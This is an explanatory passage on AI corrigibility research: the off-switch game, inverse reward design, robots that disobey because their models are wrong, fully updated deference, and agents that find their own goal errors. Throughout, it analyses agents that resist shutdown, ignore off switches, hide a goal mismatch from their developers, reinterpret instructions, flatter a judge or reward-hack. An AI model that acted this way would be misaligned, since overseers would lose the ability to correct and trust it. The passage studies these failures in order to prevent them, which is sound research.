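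Harris and colleagues propose telling the model during training how reliable its judge is. They trained a small model to check users' answers to simple sums, with a reward that partly favoured agreeing with the user. The prompt stated how easily the judge could be swayed. After training, they told the model that the judge couldn't be swayed at all, a case it had never encountered. The model then accepted wrong answers 22 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for a model trained without information about the judge.

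The method failed in three of the nine training runs, on a task far simpler than judging an agent's account of its own goals. The developer also has to know how unreliable the judge is, which is especially hard if the developer makes the same mistakes as the judge.

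## How doubt about the objective changes an agent's response to correction

An honest report of a fault helps only if people can then correct the agent. An agent that is certain of its objective has a reason to stop them, even if it has no instinct for survival, because it will usually achieve less of that objective if someone switches it off or retrains it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the remark "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper.

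Another agent might treat its objective as possibly poor evidence of what people want. If its owner reached for the off switch, it would conclude that it had probably misunderstood, which would give it its own reason to stop.

### The off-switch game

In the game, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but doesn't know how much an action is worth to them. It can disable its off switch and act at once. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and letting the person allow it or press the switch.

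Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the person knows what the action is worth and allows it only when it is good, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than acting or stopping. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, even if it is almost sure which.

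A robot may choose not to defer to a person who makes mistakes. If it is certain that an action is worth +10, it expects only 9.5 from deferring to someone who errs 5 per cent of the time, so it acts without deferring. If it is wrong and the action is worth −20, acting loses 20 points, whereas deferring would have lost 1 point on average.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to someone who never errs | Deferring to someone who errs 5% of the time |
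|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

With these payoffs, the robot defers to the fallible person when its confidence is between about 10 and 97 per cent. The original analysis of human error assumed particular patterns of belief and error, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends it to any pattern.

Deferring is useful only because the person's decision depends on what the action is worth. If lightning hit the switch half the time, whatever the action was worth, waiting to see whether it struck would be worth −1 in the 60 per cent case, halfway between the values of acting and stopping.

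Sometimes a robot is right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no basis for choosing which action to propose. In the researchers' simulations, extra uncertainty reduced performance more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

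### Reading a reward as evidence

A reward function is evidence about what its designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer, Alice, whose robot must cross dirt paths and lawns to reach a target. She rewards it for getting there quickly and staying off the grass, and this works on all her test maps. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive through lava.

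*Inverse reward design* is the problem of working out which true objectives could have led Alice to write this reward for the maps she had in mind. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well on those maps:

P(proxy reward, given the true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces on the training maps)

The number β measures how good a designer Alice is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the true objective from the proxy reward. The training maps had no lava, so any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore learns a good deal about grass from the proxy, but nothing about lava.

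The robot also has to act cautiously on this doubt. Suppose it assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10 points, and a detour loses 3 points. The lava's average reward is 0, so a robot that maximised average reward would still drive through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot score each option by the lowest reward it gets under any plausible objective. The lava then scores −10 and the detour −3, so the robot takes the detour.

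In simulations, robots using this method were much better at avoiding lava than robots that took their reward literally. The method helped even when the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 measurements. It worked less well when Alice based her reward on a program that classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to use the raw measurements to explain behaviour planned on the classified map, and judge how unsure to be about the result.

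The method has limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask its designer about such cases. The robot's hypotheses about the objective must also include something close to the true one. The method would probably not have helped the boat in CoastRunners, because the lagoon was on the course where the boat trained. The method assumes that the reward works well in training, so circling would have looked like what the designers wanted.

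A more recent method reduces the value of uncertain rewards during training. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains an agent with several separate estimates of each action's value, and also collects ratings from several annotators. The agent chooses the action with the highest score:

score = average estimated value / (1 + penalty for disagreement)

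The penalty grows when the estimates differ or the annotators disagree. If one action has an estimated value of 8 and a penalty of 3, its score is 2. A safer action with a value of 5 and a penalty of 0.25 scores 4, so the agent prefers it.

Singha tested this on a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, which gave the agent points even though the designer did not want it to visit them. Over the last 100 runs of training, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times and Singha's agent visited them 274 times. But the average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Singha explains that the agent was avoiding the traps' reward on purpose, which accounts for most of the drop. Reaching the real goal was worth 10 points, though, so it is unclear from an average of 1.2 how often the agent reached it.

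The annotators were also simulated. The method assumes that rewards are most likely to be wrong where annotators disagree most. If every annotator liked flattery, they would all agree, and the agent would learn to flatter without penalty. Liu and colleagues' worst-case training, described earlier, has a similar weakness because it protects only against errors its assumptions allow.

### When the agent is sure of something false

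An agent can doubt only what its design allows it to doubt. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers its owner's preferences from a series of orders and then does what it thinks the owner would prefer, even if this means disobeying. This robot does better than one that always obeys if the owner sometimes gives bad orders and the robot has the right model of the owner. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't hand over control when a child accidentally switches on manual driving.

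The trouble starts when the model is wrong. Suppose a delivery robot considers only a route's time and cost, and has three routes to choose from:

| Route | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 minutes | £1 |
| Back streets | 20 minutes | £2 |
| Ring road | 30 minutes | £3 |

A robot's owner orders it to use the back streets because they are quiet. No weighting of time and cost makes that route the single best one, so the robot decides the order is a mistake and goes another way.

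Simulations by Milli and colleagues confirmed this pattern. Robots whose models left out things the owner cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if they had followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Designers who are unsure which features matter should therefore err on the side of including extra ones.

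Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to check its model. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and records how often it would have obeyed if it had followed its model instead. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. A trial of ten orders improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

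Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that such checks catch only some errors. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. Suppose a robot's software treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. During the trial, its owner always orders the good action, and the robot appears to predict this perfectly. Once the robot acts alone, it always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later order to shut down.

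Carey's main example is a programmer's sign error. An action is worth either +2 or −50 to people, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The people know the action's value, and the agent can learn it from their orders. But in one case in ten, the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, and the agent believes the action is worth either +2 or +54. It then takes the action whatever anyone orders, since both values are higher than 1. An off switch that the agent can ignore makes no difference, because the agent values shutting down at 0.

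This agent is uncertain about some things and can learn from people, but its uncertainty doesn't cover the part of its program that is wrong. The sign error does harm in only 5 per cent of cases, but on average that harm outweighs what the action can gain in all the others.

Forcing the agent to obey the switch solves the problem only if the agent can't avoid situations where the switch works. Rewarding it for shutting down is no more reliable. If the reward is large, the agent will switch itself off when nothing is wrong. If the reward exactly replaces what the agent would have gained by staying on, even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, will make the agent avoid it. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that people can verify, that works even if the rest of the program is wrong, and that the agent has no incentive to remove. Carey considers this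 feasible but doesn't provide a design.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) presents this as a debate about whether the uncertain agent's behaviour is desirable or a flaw. The two sides disagree less than that suggests, since Milli and colleagues also want robots to err on the side of obedience until their models improve.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that deference can fail even without a programming error. In one example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to +90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. But her answer could be misleading, perhaps because Rob misheard or because she is fooling herself. If the chance of that is more than about 1.2 per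 cent, Rob does better by booking without asking.

Rob could still be happy to hear Alice's answer. If 2 per cent of her answers were misleading, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. An agent can therefore want to learn from people without letting them decide. Neth adds that some agents may not even want to learn, such as those that give extra weight to the worst outcome and so worry about misleading evidence.

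Rob can reasonably ignore an unreliable answer if there is good reason to be so confident about the hotel. But designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right objective, and Neth suspects that it is just as hard to write down the right initial beliefs about people's preferences. *Human Control* (2023) proves that this type of agent will accept shutdown under four conditions, including that people never request an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what those people have observed. Both of these are hard to meet in practice.

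### When the agent has learned enough

An agent that is uncertain about its objective defers to a person because the person knows something it doesn't. In *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that the agent might learn the same thing in another way.

In the earlier example, a robot that was 60 per cent confident expected 5.3 points from deferring to someone who erred 5 per cent of the time. Suppose it could instead disable its switch, study people until it knew for certain whether the action was good, and then decide. It would expect 6 points, so it would disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their game, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information.

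An agent is *fully updated* when it has learned all it can from the available evidence. It then no longer has a reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown long before it has finished learning, so that it can act on what it learns.

Designers can't solve this by making people's preferences impossible to learn. If the agent could learn nothing about those preferences from what people did, it would also learn nothing from their attempts to switch it off, and it would have no reason to defer.

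Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. The AI might ask people about colours and accept their corrections, but it would never ask whether they wanted paperclips.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that full updating is harmless if the agent learns the truth. An agent that knows what people want, and can achieve it better than they can, serves them better by staying switched on. Disaster follows only if the agent reaches a false conclusion, for instance because its initial hypotheses left out something people value. On this view, the problem is misspecified learning (described in an earlier section), which updating only exposes.

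That diagnosis seems right, and Arbital's page largely agrees with it. If the agent started with the right beliefs, little of the problem would remain. But nobody knows how to write those beliefs down, and people want an off switch because they might get them wrong. The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly argues that designing an agent to learn a good goal just restates the problem of specifying one.

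A more modest defence is that full updating may be a long way off, and doubt about the objective could be a useful stopgap while researchers improve their models of people, like the limits on capability discussed earlier. But this works only if the agent is unsure about the things that matter, and Carey's agent was certain of its mistaken belief from the start.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes what a fuller solution would need to make an agent corrigible, or willing to accept correction. The agent would have to suspect that its whole method of learning from people might be wrong, in a way it couldn't fix by collecting more evidence and applying the same method. It would then let people correct it even after it thought it had learned everything. This kind of doubt is hard to express mathematically, because an ordinary Bayesian agent would treat it as one more uncertainty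 to average over.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes deference a separate objective that doesn't depend on doubt. The agent has five objectives, including deference and keeping the off switch available, weighted so that a lower-priority objective can never outweigh a higher-priority one. For example, if deferring earned 1,000 points and the task could never earn more than 100, no belief about the task could make disobedience worthwhile. Nayebi proves that this works in a version of the off-switch game where the agent sees only part of the situation. But the agent would still have to recognise correctly what counts as deferring, so the design could fail if the agent's program confused two actions.

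### When an agent discovers its own error

In all these examples, people try to correct the agent. An agent might also notice the fault first. Suppose the customer-service agent that trained on the number of tickets it closed works out that the company wanted it to solve people's problems. It could respond in three ways:

- It accepts revision. It tells the company about the difference and cooperates with retraining.
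- It reinterprets the goal. It decides that closing a ticket is the same as solving a problem, since an unhappy customer can always open another ticket.
- It defends the goal. It keeps closing tickets and hides the difference.

If the agent simply wants to close tickets, it has a reason to defend that goal, because it will judge the retraining by the goal it has now. If it closes 1,000 tickets a week and would close 600 after retraining, it will see the correction as a loss of 400 a week. Learning what the company wanted doesn't change these numbers, just as learning about evolution doesn't usually make people want as many descendants as possible. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues more generally that a capable agent with a settled goal has reason to see human override as a loss, and that genuine uncertainty about the goal can reverse this.

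The agent would accept revision if its goal were to do whatever the company wanted, and counting tickets were only its best guess at what that was. An agent with a false world model may be easier to correct, because the correction serves its own goal. The hospital system that reads only digital records is meant to get patients the right treatment, so it should accept the correction that staff also give instructions aloud, but only if its world model allows for that possibility.

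Reinterpretation may be the hardest response to detect, since the agent can sincerely insist it is still following its original instructions. Some of the AI judges that Lynch and colleagues tested did something similar when they labelled a refusal "compliant" because it complied with Anthropic's guidelines. It would be more worrying if an agent trained to be harmless concluded that it should force people to be safe.

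There is an argument that agents will examine their own goals unprompted. Companies train agents to divide long tasks into smaller ones and to keep track of what each is for. An agent comparing products might finish sorting the reviews, ask itself why it was sorting them, and return to the comparison. If it asks why it is making the comparison, it can answer that a user requested it. If it then asks why it follows users' requests, it has no clear answer, because its reasons are implicit in its training. An agent that has learned to resolve uncertainty about its goals might try to resolve this uncertainty too.

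Reasoning can also reveal a difference between objectives that training never exposed. Researchers had to move the cheese to find out which goal the mouse in the maze had learned to pursue, but a mouse that could reason might find out by imagining the cheese somewhere else. An agent might likewise consider what its aims would imply if it ran the whole company, which no training task had covered. If it had long-term memory, its conclusions could affect everything it did afterwards.

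This argument may fail at several points. The agent may just hand over the finished comparison, because that is what its training rewarded. If the agent is a collection of habits, it may have no overall goal to discover. Current models are also poor at predicting their own behaviour, so an agent that reflected on its goals could easily reach a confident but false conclusion about them. There is little direct evidence on any of these points.

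If the argument is right, developers could have a much better chance of correcting an agent's mistaken goal while the agent is still unsure about it. An agent with several open-ended goals can't pursue all of them at full effort, so it eventually has to prioritize some over others. Once it has done so, it has a reason to protect that decision from later changes, including changes by its developers.
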